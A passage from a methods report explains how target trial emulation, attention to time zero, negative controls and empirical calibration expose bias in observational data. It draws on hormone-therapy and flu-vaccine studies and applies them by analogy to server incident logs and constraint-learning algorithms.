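An analyst who sorts the incidents by whether anyone ever forced a restart finds 8 losses in 40 incidents with one (20%) and 28 in 60 without (47%). Forced restarts seem to prevent more than half of the losses. But engineers forced a restart only on servers that had got through the first hour intact, so all 20 first-hour losses were counted in the group without a forced restart. Even if forcing a restart had doubled the risk in the second hour, causing 16 losses in 40, it would still have looked safer, at 40% against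 47%, and a learner could easily have concluded that it was permissible.

#### Users who have already survived the treatment

Prevalent users are people who were already taking a drug when the study began. Including them can make a harmful drug look protective, because the people it harmed may no longer be among them.

Suppose 1,000 people start a drug and 1,000 similar people don't. In each group, 100 people have weak hearts, and only they can have a heart attack. Their usual risk is 20% a year, but the drug raises it to 60% in the first year and has no effect after that.

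| | People on the drug | People not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First heart attacks in year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| People with no heart attack by the start of year 2 | 940 | 980 |
| First heart attacks in year 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Risk in year 2 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| First heart attacks in both years | 68 | 36 |

The drug nearly doubled the number of heart attacks over the two years, but a study that begins in year 2 and recruits only people who have not had a heart attack will find that it almost halves the risk. Most of the people the drug could hurt had heart attacks in year 1, so the study excludes them. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles.

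The remedy is a new-user design, which follows everyone from their first use. It leaves out people who started before the records began, but the analyst can't know what happened to those people early on.

#### How much the errors matter

Research on when to start dialysis shows how large these errors can be. In the randomised IDEAL trial, the hazard ratio for death was 1.04 for starting early rather than late. (This ratio compares the rates of death among patients still alive in each group, so 1 means no difference.) Fu reports that a target trial emulation gave 0.96, while two common designs with a misplaced time zero gave 1.58 and 1.46. All three analyses of records adjusted for recorded differences between patients, so the timing errors alone were enough to make early dialysis appear to increase the risk of death.

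#### Choosing a time zero for people who do nothing

People who don't start a treatment have no first prescription, and they may be eligible on many different dates. Hernán and Robins suggest either picking one eligible date for each person or running a series of small trials, for example one starting each month. Someone who remains eligible can enter as a non-starter in January and February and as a starter in March. The analyst then pools the trials and accounts for people who appear more than once.

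It is also hard to assign cases to groups when a strategy gives people time to act, such as "force a restart after an hour if the server is still intact". During that hour, every server's record also fits the strategy "never force a restart". Hernán and Robins describe a solution in which the analyst puts a copy of each case in each group. The analyst drops, or censors, a copy as soon as its record departs from its group's strategy, and gives more weight to the similar copies that remain.

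Each group starts with a copy of all 100 frozen servers, so both have the same 20 early losses. After an hour, each group drops 40 of its remaining 80 copies because the engineers did something else with those servers. The other 40 count double, so their 8 losses become 16. Both groups end with 36 losses in 100, which is correct because forcing a restart made no difference. Doubling is right only if the engineers' choice had nothing to do with the risk. Otherwise, the weights must account for the reasons for the choice, and the log must contain those reasons.

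### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Timing errors are part of the usual explanation for why observational studies of hormone therapy disagreed with the Women's Health Initiative. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women taking oestrogen with progestin had 0.66 times other women's risk of coronary heart disease. The Nurses' Health Study, which followed 70,533 American women after menopause, found a similar difference. In 2000, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues reported in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* that women currently taking hormones had 0.61 times the risk of women who had never taken them. For oestrogen with progestin, the figure was 0.64.

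About 85% of the follow-up time for current users came from women who had already taken hormones for at least two years. The study also asked about hormones only every two years. If a woman started just after one questionnaire and had a heart attack before the next, the researchers counted her as a non-user. They acknowledged that this limited what they could learn about the first months of treatment.

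The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. Its monitoring board recommended stopping early because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003), in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, reported a final hazard ratio of 1.24, with 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 on the placebo. The ratio was 1.81 in the first year, between 1.25 and 1.45 in each of the next four, and 0.70 after that. Manson and colleagues warn that the later ratios could be too low because susceptible women on hormones had already had heart attacks. Depletion of susceptibles can therefore affect a randomised trial too, if its later years are analysed separately.

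*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) treated the Nurses' Health Study as a series of trials. Each trial compared eligible women who started oestrogen plus progestin with eligible women who didn't.

| Study and comparison | Soon after starting | Whole follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study, current users of any hormones against never-users | 0.40 in the first year (0.21 to 0.77) | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71) |
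| Women's Health Initiative, hormones against placebo | 1.81 in the first year (1.09 to 3.01) | 1.24 (1.00 to 1.54) |
| Nurses' Health Study reanalysed, starters against non-starters | 1.42 in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) |

The reanalysis of the same cohort removed the apparent protection and suggested early harm. It didn't reproduce the trial's result exactly. The early estimate is compatible with no harm, and the reanalysis's estimate of 0.96 is lower than the trial's 1.24, although the intervals overlap. The researchers also knew the trial's result when they designed the reanalysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

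Hernán and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference to the length of follow-up and the time since menopause. Their ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports a similar pattern in the Women's Health Initiative's hormone trials taken together. The ratio was 0.76 for women less than ten years past menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it and 1.28 for the rest, though only the last clearly differed from 1. So the original studies may have missed the early harm and also described women who were closer to menopause than most women in the trial.

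*Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Johansson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Swedish women aged 50 to 58, the usual age for starting treatment today. The study emulated 138 monthly trials. The first included only 331 women who started hormones and 8 cardiovascular events, far too few to analyse alone, but the 138 together included 77,512 starters. Over two years, women who started oral oestrogen with progestin developed ischaemic heart disease at 1.21 times the rate of women who didn't start (1.00 to 1.46). This result is much closer to that of the randomised trial than to those of the older cohorts, even though these women were younger.

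### How often emulations agree with trials

Successfully reproducing one trial proves little about a method, so researchers have tried to reproduce many at once. RCT-DUPLICATE, whose main results appeared in 2023, used three American databases of insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised drug trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between RCT-DUPLICATE's results and those of the trials, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly.

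Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, investigated the disagreements in 29 of the pairs. They used a measure that equals 1 when emulations and trials differ only by chance. It was 1.90 for the 29 pairs but fell to 1.00 after they allowed for three features of the trials:

- treatment began in hospital, where claims data don't record it;
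- patients had to stop some of their existing drugs on joining the trial, so the result partly reflected the effect of stopping;
- the drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often gave up sooner.

These features suggest that many emulations disagreed with their trials because they addressed a slightly different question. But Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from 1,024 possible combinations using only 29 pairs, so they would probably fit new trials less well. RCT-DUPLICATE had also selected trials that looked feasible to emulate.

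Wang and colleagues collected a wider set of 106 pairs from 49 studies, including RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was only 0.58, and the two results were statistically compatible in 79% of pairs. They then picked out the 62 pairs in which the records had reasonable equivalents for the trial's comparator and outcome, and the trial had none of four awkward features (the three above and one other). In these close emulations, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% of pairs were compatible, which implies 68% among the other 44. Agreement also tended to be worse when the two groups of patients differed in age or sex, or when the records captured the outcome poorly.

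An emulation with a very wide margin of error is compatible with almost anything, so a compatible result isn't always accurate. The comparison is also possible only where somebody has run a trial. Of the 541 studies that Wang and colleagues excluded after reading them in full, 446 had imitated hypothetical trials. Nobody can tell whether agreement would be better or worse for those studies. Most questions about prohibitions would fall into this group.

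Readers can judge an emulation only if its authors describe the protocol, but a 2023 review of 200 such studies found that only 58% described it fully. Baumeister and colleagues recommend following the TARGET statement, a 2025 guideline on how to report studies that emulate a target trial. Good reporting makes missing information easier to see but doesn't supply it. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) argues that the word "emulation" may suggest too close a likeness to a trial, because records can't reproduce random assignment or blinding.

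### A protocol for forced restarts

The server company could write a protocol to test whether forcing a restart loses more data than restarting normally. The protocol below applies the medical method by analogy and is not based on a published test in constraint learning.

| Part | Target trial | Emulation from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A server has stopped responding, both kinds of restart are possible, and nobody has tried a repair yet | The same, from the time of the alert and a list of every attempted repair |
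| Strategies | Force a restart, or restart normally. Afterwards, engineers do what they think best | The first kind of restart that the engineer tried |
| Assignment | By lot, separately for servers with and without a fresh backup | The engineer's choice, adjusted for backup status, type of server and type of fault, all as they stood at the alert |
| Time zero | The moment of the draw | The moment of the first restart command |
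| Follow-up | The next 24 hours | The same |
| Outcome | Data loss, according to an automatic check of every server | Recorded data losses, provided that engineers checked equally carefully after both kinds of restart |
| Causal contrast | Difference in risk between the two first actions, whatever follows | The same |
| Analysis | Compare the two loss rates | Find the loss rates for each backup status, then average them over all incidents |

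Several rows require more information than the log contains. The log lists only one action per incident. If an engineer tries an ordinary restart, fails and then forces one, the protocol counts the incident as an ordinary restart because that was the first action. A log that lists only the last action would count it as a forced restart, which would make forcing look more harmful than it is because the server was already in worse condition.

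The most serious gap is backup status. *Invited commentary* warns that emulated trials are invalid without appropriate data and adjustment, and nobody can fill in the assignment row without knowing which servers had a backup. The date of each backup also matters, because an engineer who has already decided to force a restart may make a backup first. The protocol should then treat that backup as part of a different strategy, "back up, then force a restart". The table therefore requires backup status at the alert, before the engineer made a decision.

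The company can carry out the analysis with the old backup records if it assumes that every incident was eligible and that the log lists first actions. For forced restarts, this gives the same loss rate as before, 32.2%. The backup records do not show how the 1,938 losses after ordinary restarts divide between servers with and without backups, but the average loss rate for ordinary restarts is between 1.9% and 2.3% however they divide. The difference in risk is therefore about 30 percentage points, compared with half a point from the log alone.

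With 40 forced restarts without a backup, the 95% interval around that 32.2% runs from about 20% to 46%. Engineers who forced a restart without a backup may also have faced unusually bad faults. The protocol includes the type of fault for this reason, but 40 incidents are too few to divide much further.

#### Engineers who learned which risks they could take

Depletion of susceptibles can also affect a log of experienced engineers. Suppose 20 engineers join a company and each forces ten restarts in the first year. Ten of them look after old servers, where a forced restart loses data 20% of the time, and the other ten look after new servers, where it loses data 1% of the time. Together they lose data in 21 of 200 forced restarts, or 10.5%. The engineers with old servers then stop forcing restarts.

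If the log begins in the second year, it will contain only forced restarts on new servers, with a loss rate of about 1%. Everyone in it is a prevalent user. A software agent that learns from this log and then works on all the servers is a new user, and its loss rate will be closer to 10.5%.

The company could follow each engineer, including former employees, from their first forced restart on each type of server. It could also record the type of server, so that the absence of forced restarts on old servers would at least be visible. Some of what experienced engineers learn is harder to record. For example, they may hear from the disk that a server is still writing data, and leave it alone. Following engineers from their first restart can't adjust for that, although their first attempts may better show how an agent without this knowledge would do.

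#### Offline reinforcement learning

It is unclear how far offline reinforcement learning has adopted target trials, but it studies similar objects to epidemiology. A learner's policy is what epidemiologists call a dynamic strategy, which changes the treatment as the patient's condition changes. Hernán and Robins consider their approach most useful for such strategies. Both fields also use weights based on how likely people were to choose each action.

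A protocol would also specify who is eligible and when each decision begins. Intensive-care records, for instance, may include patients who were already on a vasopressor when the record started. A learner that treats the first recorded dose as a new decision will repeat the prevalent-user error, however good its weights are.

### Trials that nobody could run

The protocol fails for deleting the standby copy. The experiment would test whether engineers who need disk space lose more data by deleting the standby copy than by removing old files or adding storage. In the earlier example, 500 incidents called for more space and engineers left the standby copy alone in all 500, so the group that deleted it is empty. If the engineers' accounts didn't allow them to delete the copy, no incident was eligible, because nobody could have been assigned to delete it.

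The company would also be unlikely to approve a real trial that deleted standby copies at random on live servers. An emulation may still be possible. *Target Trial Emulation*, an overview for researchers on inflammatory bowel disease, explains that the imagined trial need not be feasible and doesn't face the same ethical limits, because the data already exist. Epidemiologists can study smoking this way because many people smoke. Likewise, no manager would agree to force restarts at random on servers without a backup, but engineers have forced restarts on such servers 40 times and the results are available. There are no such results for deleting standby copies.

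Asking whether anyone would approve the trial can still help explain why an action is rare. If the company would restore a snapshot in a random half of suitable incidents, snapshot restores are probably not rare because of a prohibition, and the company can run the real trial instead of emulating one. If managers refuse to delete the standby copy on even ten live servers, they already believe that deletion is dangerous, and somebody can ask them why. Their answer may include a condition missing from the log, such as "never while the main copy is failing". But it is still an opinion about the harm, not a measurement, and it could be wrong, as many doctors were when they were confident that hormones protected the heart.

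Baumeister and colleagues advise changing the question or abandoning the study when the data can't support the protocol. One possible change would be to compare servers whose standby copy had failed on its own with servers whose copy still worked. This could show how risky it is to run without a standby copy for a day or a week. But Fu points out, using body weight as an example, that the effect of a condition can depend on how it came about. Surgery and exercise may lower someone's weight by the same amount but affect their health differently. When a standby copy fails, the other backups remain, but a mistaken deletion command may remove them too, so a study of failed copies could make deletion look much safer than it is.

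## Using actions and outcomes known to be unrelated to detect bias

An emulated trial can follow a careful protocol and still give a wrong answer if people chose their actions for reasons nobody recorded. An analyst can look for signs of this by running the same analysis on a question whose answer is known. If the result shows harm from an action known to be harmless, the estimate for the suspected action may be just as wrong. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a network of researchers who study health records, calls such questions control hypotheses.

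Most of them use a negative control, which is an action or outcome with no causal link to the matter studied. A negative control outcome is one that the action of interest can't cause, and a negative control exposure is an action that can't cause the outcome of interest. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues, which also requires the control to share the sources of bias that could distort the main result.

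The second condition excludes things that are merely irrelevant. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) expect other foods to make good controls for research on diet, but not the last digit of a person's zip code. People choose foods for reasons that may also affect their health, whereas the last digit of a zip code has nothing to do with food choices or health.

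*A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2018) describes two typical uses. After the 1981 earthquake in Athens, deaths from heart disease rose within days. Researchers also checked deaths from cancer, which stress is unlikely to cause that quickly, and found no increase. This supported their view that stress had caused the heart disease deaths. In rural southern India, children had slightly more diarrhoea where the water contained more *E. coli*. But they also had more coughs and congestion, which the bacteria are unlikely to cause, so at least part of the link with diarrhoea probably had another explanation.

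### Flu vaccination before the flu arrives

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested whether the vaccine was responsible for the implausibly low death rates among vaccinated older people. They studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after each flu season. A flu vaccine can't prevent flu deaths when the virus isn't circulating, so the period before the season served as a negative control.

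| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

Vaccinated people seemed best protected when there was no flu. The figure of 0.39 shows that they were already much less likely to die for reasons unrelated to the vaccine's effect on flu. Jackson and colleagues conclude that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain the whole difference during the flu season. The vaccine may still have had an effect, but this comparison couldn't reveal it.

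They also adjusted for recorded illnesses, the usual remedy, using diagnosis codes from medical visits. This moved the estimates further from 1 in every period. Without the control period, an analyst might have taken the adjusted result as stronger evidence for the vaccine.

Neither control period shows how large the bias was during the season, because the bias seems to fade with time. Perhaps many of the people who were too ill to be vaccinated in the autumn died in the following months. Dividing the result during the season by the result before it, to remove the bias, gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing by the result after the season gives 0.76, a reduction of 24%.

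A control can also help check whether a correction for bias worked. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported on a 2008 study led by Michael L. Jackson in which vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season. After the researchers better accounted for who was frail and sick, that difference almost disappeared, as it should have. They could then be more confident in the same analysis during the season. Jackson still wanted his grandmother to get the vaccine because it was safe and might help a little, according to Infection Control Today's *Flu Vaccine May Not Protect Seniors Well*.

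### Phone calls that seem to lose data

The same check could have exposed the bias at the second invented company, where failover looked about nine times as dangerous as the alternative because engineers used it mostly in severe incidents. Suppose the engineers also phone a manager, who only records the incident. They call in 10% of severe incidents and 0.1% of mild ones, as often as they use failover, but independently of it.

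The log would then show data losses in about 24% of incidents with a phone call and 1.8% of those without, so calling would seem almost 14 times as dangerous as not calling. A call can't destroy data, so even an analyst who knew nothing about severity would realise that the comparison was unfair.

The analyst could also divide failover's ratio of 9.2 by the phone call's ratio of 13.7. The result, 0.67, is failover's true effect in severe incidents. This effectively uses the phone call as an active comparator, which Bots and colleagues note is a special kind of negative control exposure.

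The division works here only because severity affects both actions equally. If engineers made phone calls in just 2% of severe incidents, calls would look about 8 times as dangerous, and the corrected ratio for failover would be 1.16, so a useful action would again look harmful. The phone calls would still reveal the bias but would no longer measure it correctly.

### Calibration against many harmless actions

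Schuemie and colleagues use dozens of imperfect controls instead of relying on one perfectly matched control. The results for harmless actions show how far off a method's estimates typically are when there is no effect.

They repeated two published drug-safety studies on new data, one on whether isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, injures the liver, and the other on whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the upper gut. For controls, they looked for drugs that didn't cause these problems according to their labels, a reference book and the medical literature. They found 37 for liver injury and 67 for bleeding, and had enough data to analyse 34 and 46 of them, respectively.

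They used three designs. The cohort design compared people on isoniazid with other tuberculosis patients. The case–control design compared sertraline use in people with and without bleeding. The self-controlled design compared each person's time on the drug with their time off it. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of the harmless drugs would give a statistically significant result.

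| Design | Significant results for harmless drugs | The same after calibration | Calibrated p-value for the drug of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (isoniazid) | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 0.01 |
| Case–control (sertraline) | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled (sertraline) | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 0.84 |

Before calibration, all three designs gave p-values below 0.001 for sertraline. But Schuemie and colleagues found that in the case–control design, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 while harmless drugs averaged about 2.5, so sertraline no longer looked dangerous by comparison. The cohort design had almost no bias on average, yet half of the harmless drugs gave significant results because the design made some look dangerous and others protective.

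Calibration replaces the assumption that a harmless action has a ratio of exactly 1 with the range of ratios that harmless actions actually received. Let $y$ be the logarithm of an estimated risk ratio and $\tau$ its standard error, which reflects chance. The bias in each analysis comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which the analyst estimates from the controls. The test for a suspect action changes as follows:

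$$z = \frac{y}{\tau} \quad\longrightarrow\quad z_{\text{cal}} = \frac{y - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Suppose that a company has forty actions that can't lose data, such as phoning a manager or saving a copy of the error messages. Their log risk ratios have a mean of 0.4 and, after allowing for chance, a spread of 0.3. The average harmless action therefore looks about 1.5 times as dangerous as it is. A suspect action has a log ratio of 0.9, which is a ratio of about 2.5, with a standard error of 0.2. The ordinary calculation gives $z = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, a result that chance alone would produce about seven times in a million. The calibrated value is

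$$z_{\text{cal}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.4}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 1.4$$

Harmless actions would produce a result at least this far from their average about 17% of the time. The best estimate of the action's true ratio falls to about 1.65, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.3.

A longer log would still leave the result inconclusive. Even if the company had so many records of the suspect action that its standard error fell to zero, $z_{\text{cal}}$ would rise only to 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. The remaining uncertainty comes from bias, which collecting more records in the same way doesn't reduce.

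#### The price of fewer false alarms

Schuemie and colleagues expect calibration to cause many more true effects to be missed. In the invented company, if every action's estimate has a standard error of 0.2, calibration reduces the share of harmless actions wrongly found dangerous from about 51% to 2.5%. But it also reduces the chance of detecting an action that doubles the risk from 97% to 48%. If the company forbade every action found dangerous, calibration would lead it to forbid far fewer harmless actions but permit more dangerous ones.

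Schuemie and colleagues also applied calibration to published results from observational studies of medical treatments. Of these results, 82% were statistically significant, but only 38% remained significant after calibration for an assumed small bias that averaged zero. They did not measure the bias in each study, and they say that every database needs its own calibration. The figures therefore show how sensitive the literature is to small biases, but they do not identify which findings are wrong.

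*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested calibration on simulated data, where the true effect is known. It used 500 simulations of 50,000 patients for each of several kinds of bias. In most scenarios, calibrated intervals contained the true effect more often than uncalibrated ones, especially when the bias came from an unrecorded circumstance. The estimates did not consistently move closer to the truth. Calibration helped much more when the controls were well matched, but it helped a little even when they were badly matched. Calibration is therefore better at showing how uncertain an estimate is than at correcting it.

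### Correcting an estimate with two controls

A single control outcome usually can't show how much bias to remove. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen give an example in which the analyst knows the form of every equation and still can't tell whether the action helps or harms. The analyst also needs to know how strongly the hidden circumstance affects the outcome of interest relative to its effect on the control outcome. They obtain this ratio by adding a control action.

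Suppose a third company's log shows more data losses after failover, and an analyst suspects incident severity is responsible. The control outcome is a customer complaint that reached a separate support desk before the engineer acted and that the engineer never saw. The control action is a phone call to a manager who only takes notes. The table shows how many more complaints and losses there were per 100 incidents with each action than without it, comparing incidents that were alike in the other action.

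| Comparison | Earlier complaints | Data losses |
|---|---|---|
| With failover against without | 12 more | 4 more |
| With a phone call against without | 4 more | 2 more |

Neither action can have caused earlier complaints, so the first column reflects severity. The phone calls can't have caused data losses either, so the second row shows that severity adds half as many losses as complaints. The 12 extra complaints in incidents with failover therefore imply 6 extra losses from severity. There were only 4 extra losses, so failover prevented 2 losses per 100 incidents.

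In symbols, let $A$ be the action of interest, $Y$ its outcome, $Z$ the control action and $W$ the control outcome. If $D_{AY}$ is the difference in the rate of $Y$ with and without $A$, and the other terms have the corresponding meanings, then

$$\text{effect} = D_{AY} - \frac{D_{ZY}}{D_{ZW}}\, D_{AW} = 4 - \frac{2}{4} \times 12 = -2$$

This is the simplest case of what Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen call a confounding bridge. In general, the bridge is a function $b$ that converts the control outcome into a substitute for the real one. For every value of the hidden circumstance $U$, it must satisfy

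$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=a] = \mathbb{E}[b(W,a) \mid U, A=a]$$

The average of $b(W,a)$ over all incidents is then the average outcome there would be if everyone took action $a$. The analyst can't check this equation directly because $U$ is unrecorded, but can use the control action to find $b$.

The method assumes that $U$ accounts for all the remaining confounding and that a suitable bridge exists. Among incidents with the same action and the same hidden circumstances, the control action must be unrelated to either outcome. The controls must also contain enough information about $U$. If $U$ has only two values, such as severe and mild, $Z$ and $W$ need only be associated among incidents with the same action. The simple formula also assumes that failover prevents as many losses in mild incidents as in severe ones, but a longer version does not.

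A small violation can reverse the result. If the manager gave advice that prevented one loss per 100 incidents, calls would be associated with only one extra loss instead of two. The formula would then give $4 - \frac{1}{4} \times 12 = 1$, so failover would appear to cause losses.

Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen applied the method to air pollution and deaths. A standard analysis found that fine particles had a significant short-term effect, but the corrected estimate was closer to zero. Tomorrow's pollution is a convenient control action because it can't cause today's deaths.

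Some methods use only a control outcome but make stronger assumptions. One treats the result a person would have had without the treatment as a stand-in for all hidden factors. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) shows that this method's estimates can be badly wrong if the stand-in misses part of what links the treatment to the control outcome.

#### Proxies in reinforcement learning

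A learner that plans several steps ahead can use earlier observations as controls. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, consider doctors who know how frail a patient is, although the log doesn't record it. Frailty lasts, so it affects both the patient's previous condition and the present one. The method combines these two observations, called proxies, to estimate the average reward of a new policy without measuring frailty.

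The method can't work if the hidden circumstance is drawn independently at each step, because earlier observations then contain no information about the current circumstance. For the server company, earlier incidents on the same server might help show whether it usually has a backup, but probably not how severe today's fault is.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos tried the method on simulated intensive-care patients with four recorded states of health and a hidden risk that was either high or low. The learned policy earned about 1.4% more than one learned without the correction. This is weak support for the theory, because the gain is small and the proof doesn't cover the example. The proof requires inverting a matrix that links recorded observations to complete situations, which is possible only if there are equally many of both. Here the log distinguishes only the four states of health, while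 the two levels of risk make eight complete situations.

The method estimates rewards and how events unfold, but not prohibitions. A constraint learner could still use the corrected rewards, since most such learners need to know how much reward an unused action would have offered.

### Missed biases and false alarms

A negative control can miss a bias because, as Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out, two biases in opposite directions may cancel out. Engineers might phone a manager mainly in severe incidents, which makes calls look dangerous, but also mainly during office hours, when specialists are around to save the data. The calls could then have a ratio of 1 even though severity still distorts the result for failover.

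Controls are also poor at detecting errors that pull estimates towards "no effect". If the log wrongly lists some failovers as ordinary restarts, the two actions will look more alike than they are. A harmless action used as a control has a true ratio of 1, so similar errors in its records don't change its result.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, where the control has a bias that the main comparison doesn't share. This can depend on the study's design. Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, discuss hip fractures as a control in studies of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Fractures can show how the pandemic changed people's use of hospitals if a study compares the same person at different times, but not if it compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, because the pandemic was then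 at the same stage for both groups.

A control may reveal a bias without identifying its source. A 2007 study reported that flu vaccination cut older people's deaths by about half, and critics attributed this to unrecorded differences in health. Hanley (2025), in *When a hole is very small*, presents an article in which James Brophy and colleagues attribute it to immortal time instead. The study seems to have counted people as vaccinated from 1 October, although many would have had the vaccine later and so must have survived until then. If most vaccinations took place over the next three months and had no effect, this error alone would give a relative risk of about 0.45. Hanley adds that the 2006 study counted the time correctly, so immortal time doesn't explain its result before the flu season.

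Finding no association for a control doesn't prove that the main result is unbiased. If phone calls had a ratio of 1.0 with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.5, bias could still more than double a ratio. Even when the control result is precise, Penning de Vries and Groenwold note that a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main comparison.

Researchers often don't explain why a negative control should share the relevant bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Researchers didn't name the type of bias they were looking for in 43.5% of the papers, and they justified the assumption that the control shared it in only 4.3%.

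These objections are good reasons not to treat passing a control test as proof that an analysis is unbiased, but controls are still useful. An analysis without them also assumes that nothing important is missing, and offers fewer chances to discover that the assumption is wrong. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which bias to look for, which direction to expect it in and what will count as no association. They also suggest ranking several controls in advance by how well they meet the conditions, since averaging controls with opposite biases could hide the bias. Schuemie and colleagues argue that a few wrongly chosen controls shouldn't change a calibration much, and Bingyu Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, studies calibration when only some of the controls are valid.

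### Testing a constraint learner on harmless actions

A company could test a constraint learner by analogy with the medical method. It could pick rare actions that it knows to be harmless, run the learner without labeling them as harmless, and count how many it forbids.

The harmless actions must be rare for the same kinds of reasons that the suspect action might be, and they must look just as useful to the learner. Most constraint-inference methods forbid an unused action only if it seems to offer a high reward, so they would pass a test that used pointless actions even if they wrongly forbid useful ones. A better control for deleting the standby copy would be another quick way to free disk space that engineers at a different site use safely every day, but that nobody at this site has heard of.

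The test must also include actions known to be dangerous, because a learner that never forbids anything would pass a test that used only harmless ones. Medical researchers call the dangerous cases positive controls. *Selecting the most informative positive and negative controls for self-controlled case series* (Rudan, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2024) describes studies of COVID-19 vaccines that checked for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that vaccines can cause. The studies found the expected increase in the first week after the first dose, which showed that their method could detect a real harm.

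If a learner uses outcomes, the company can make positive controls by adding invented losses to the records of a harmless action until the action's loss rate doubles. If a learner uses only the absence of an action, the positive controls have to be rules that engineers already obey, such as never reformatting a disk in use, and the company must withhold those rules from the learner.

Suppose the company tests three learners on 40 harmless and 40 dangerous actions, none of which appears in the log. Each learner also forbids deleting the standby copy. Before the test, the company thought there was a 20% chance that this action should be forbidden.

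| Learner | Harmless actions forbidden | Dangerous actions forbidden | Chance that the ban on deletion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids everything absent from the log | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 20% |
| Moderately selective | 12 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 43% |
| Very selective | 2 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 79% |

The last column depends on how much more often the learner forbids dangerous actions than harmless ones. The very selective learner forbids 75% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones, so its ban multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by 15, from 1:4 to 15:4. The first learner would have forbidden the action either way, so its ban provides no information.

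This test provides evidence about deletion even though the log contains no outcomes for it. But the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the test actions resemble deletion. Forty actions of each kind is also a small sample. The learner forbade 2 of the 40 harmless actions, so its true rate of false prohibitions could be from about 1% to 17%. Engineers may also avoid known dangers most consistently, so the learner could do worse on a danger that nobody has recognised.

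#### Outcomes recorded before the action

Another check doesn't require a list of harmless actions. A webinar from the Sentinel Initiative, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring drug safety, gives past outcomes as an example of negative controls, because the future can't cause the past. The company could retrain the learner, replacing data losses with something recorded before the engineer acted, such as disk errors in the previous hour. Any action the retrained learner forbids must have a bad record because of the state of the server rather than the action's effects.

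Suppose that at the second company, 40% of severe incidents and 2% of mild ones had such errors. The errors would then have preceded about 34% of failovers but 4% of the incidents that engineers handled another way. From this difference, the analyst would know that the groups had differed from the start, and could also adjust for the errors as a partial record of severity.

The times in the log have to be right. Trang and colleagues describe a study in which doctors asked about past asthma attacks when giving a flu vaccine and recorded them under that day's date, so attacks from before the vaccination could seem to follow it. Engineers who write up an incident afterwards may similarly record a data loss as coming after the restart when it came before.

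#### What constraint-learning studies have done

None of the main constraint-learning studies, from Scobee and Sastry's in 2019 to Zhang and colleagues' in 2026, used negative controls to test its learner on a log of people's ordinary work, and it is unclear whether any other study has. Scobee and Sastry came close, as did Kim and colleagues, by counting the places their learners wrongly marked as forbidden. They could do this because they had placed the obstacle or built the maze themselves. Negative controls would allow a similar count in a real log, where people know whether some actions are forbidden even though nobody knows all the rules.

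The dose limits that Fang and colleagues learned from sepsis records would be a good first test case. Their learned cost may have reflected little more than how ill the patients were. Doctors probably order more blood tests for their sickest patients, but an extra test is very unlikely to kill anyone. If the same method learned a strict limit on blood tests, its limit on vasopressors would deserve much less trust.

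## How much a hidden circumstance would have to matter

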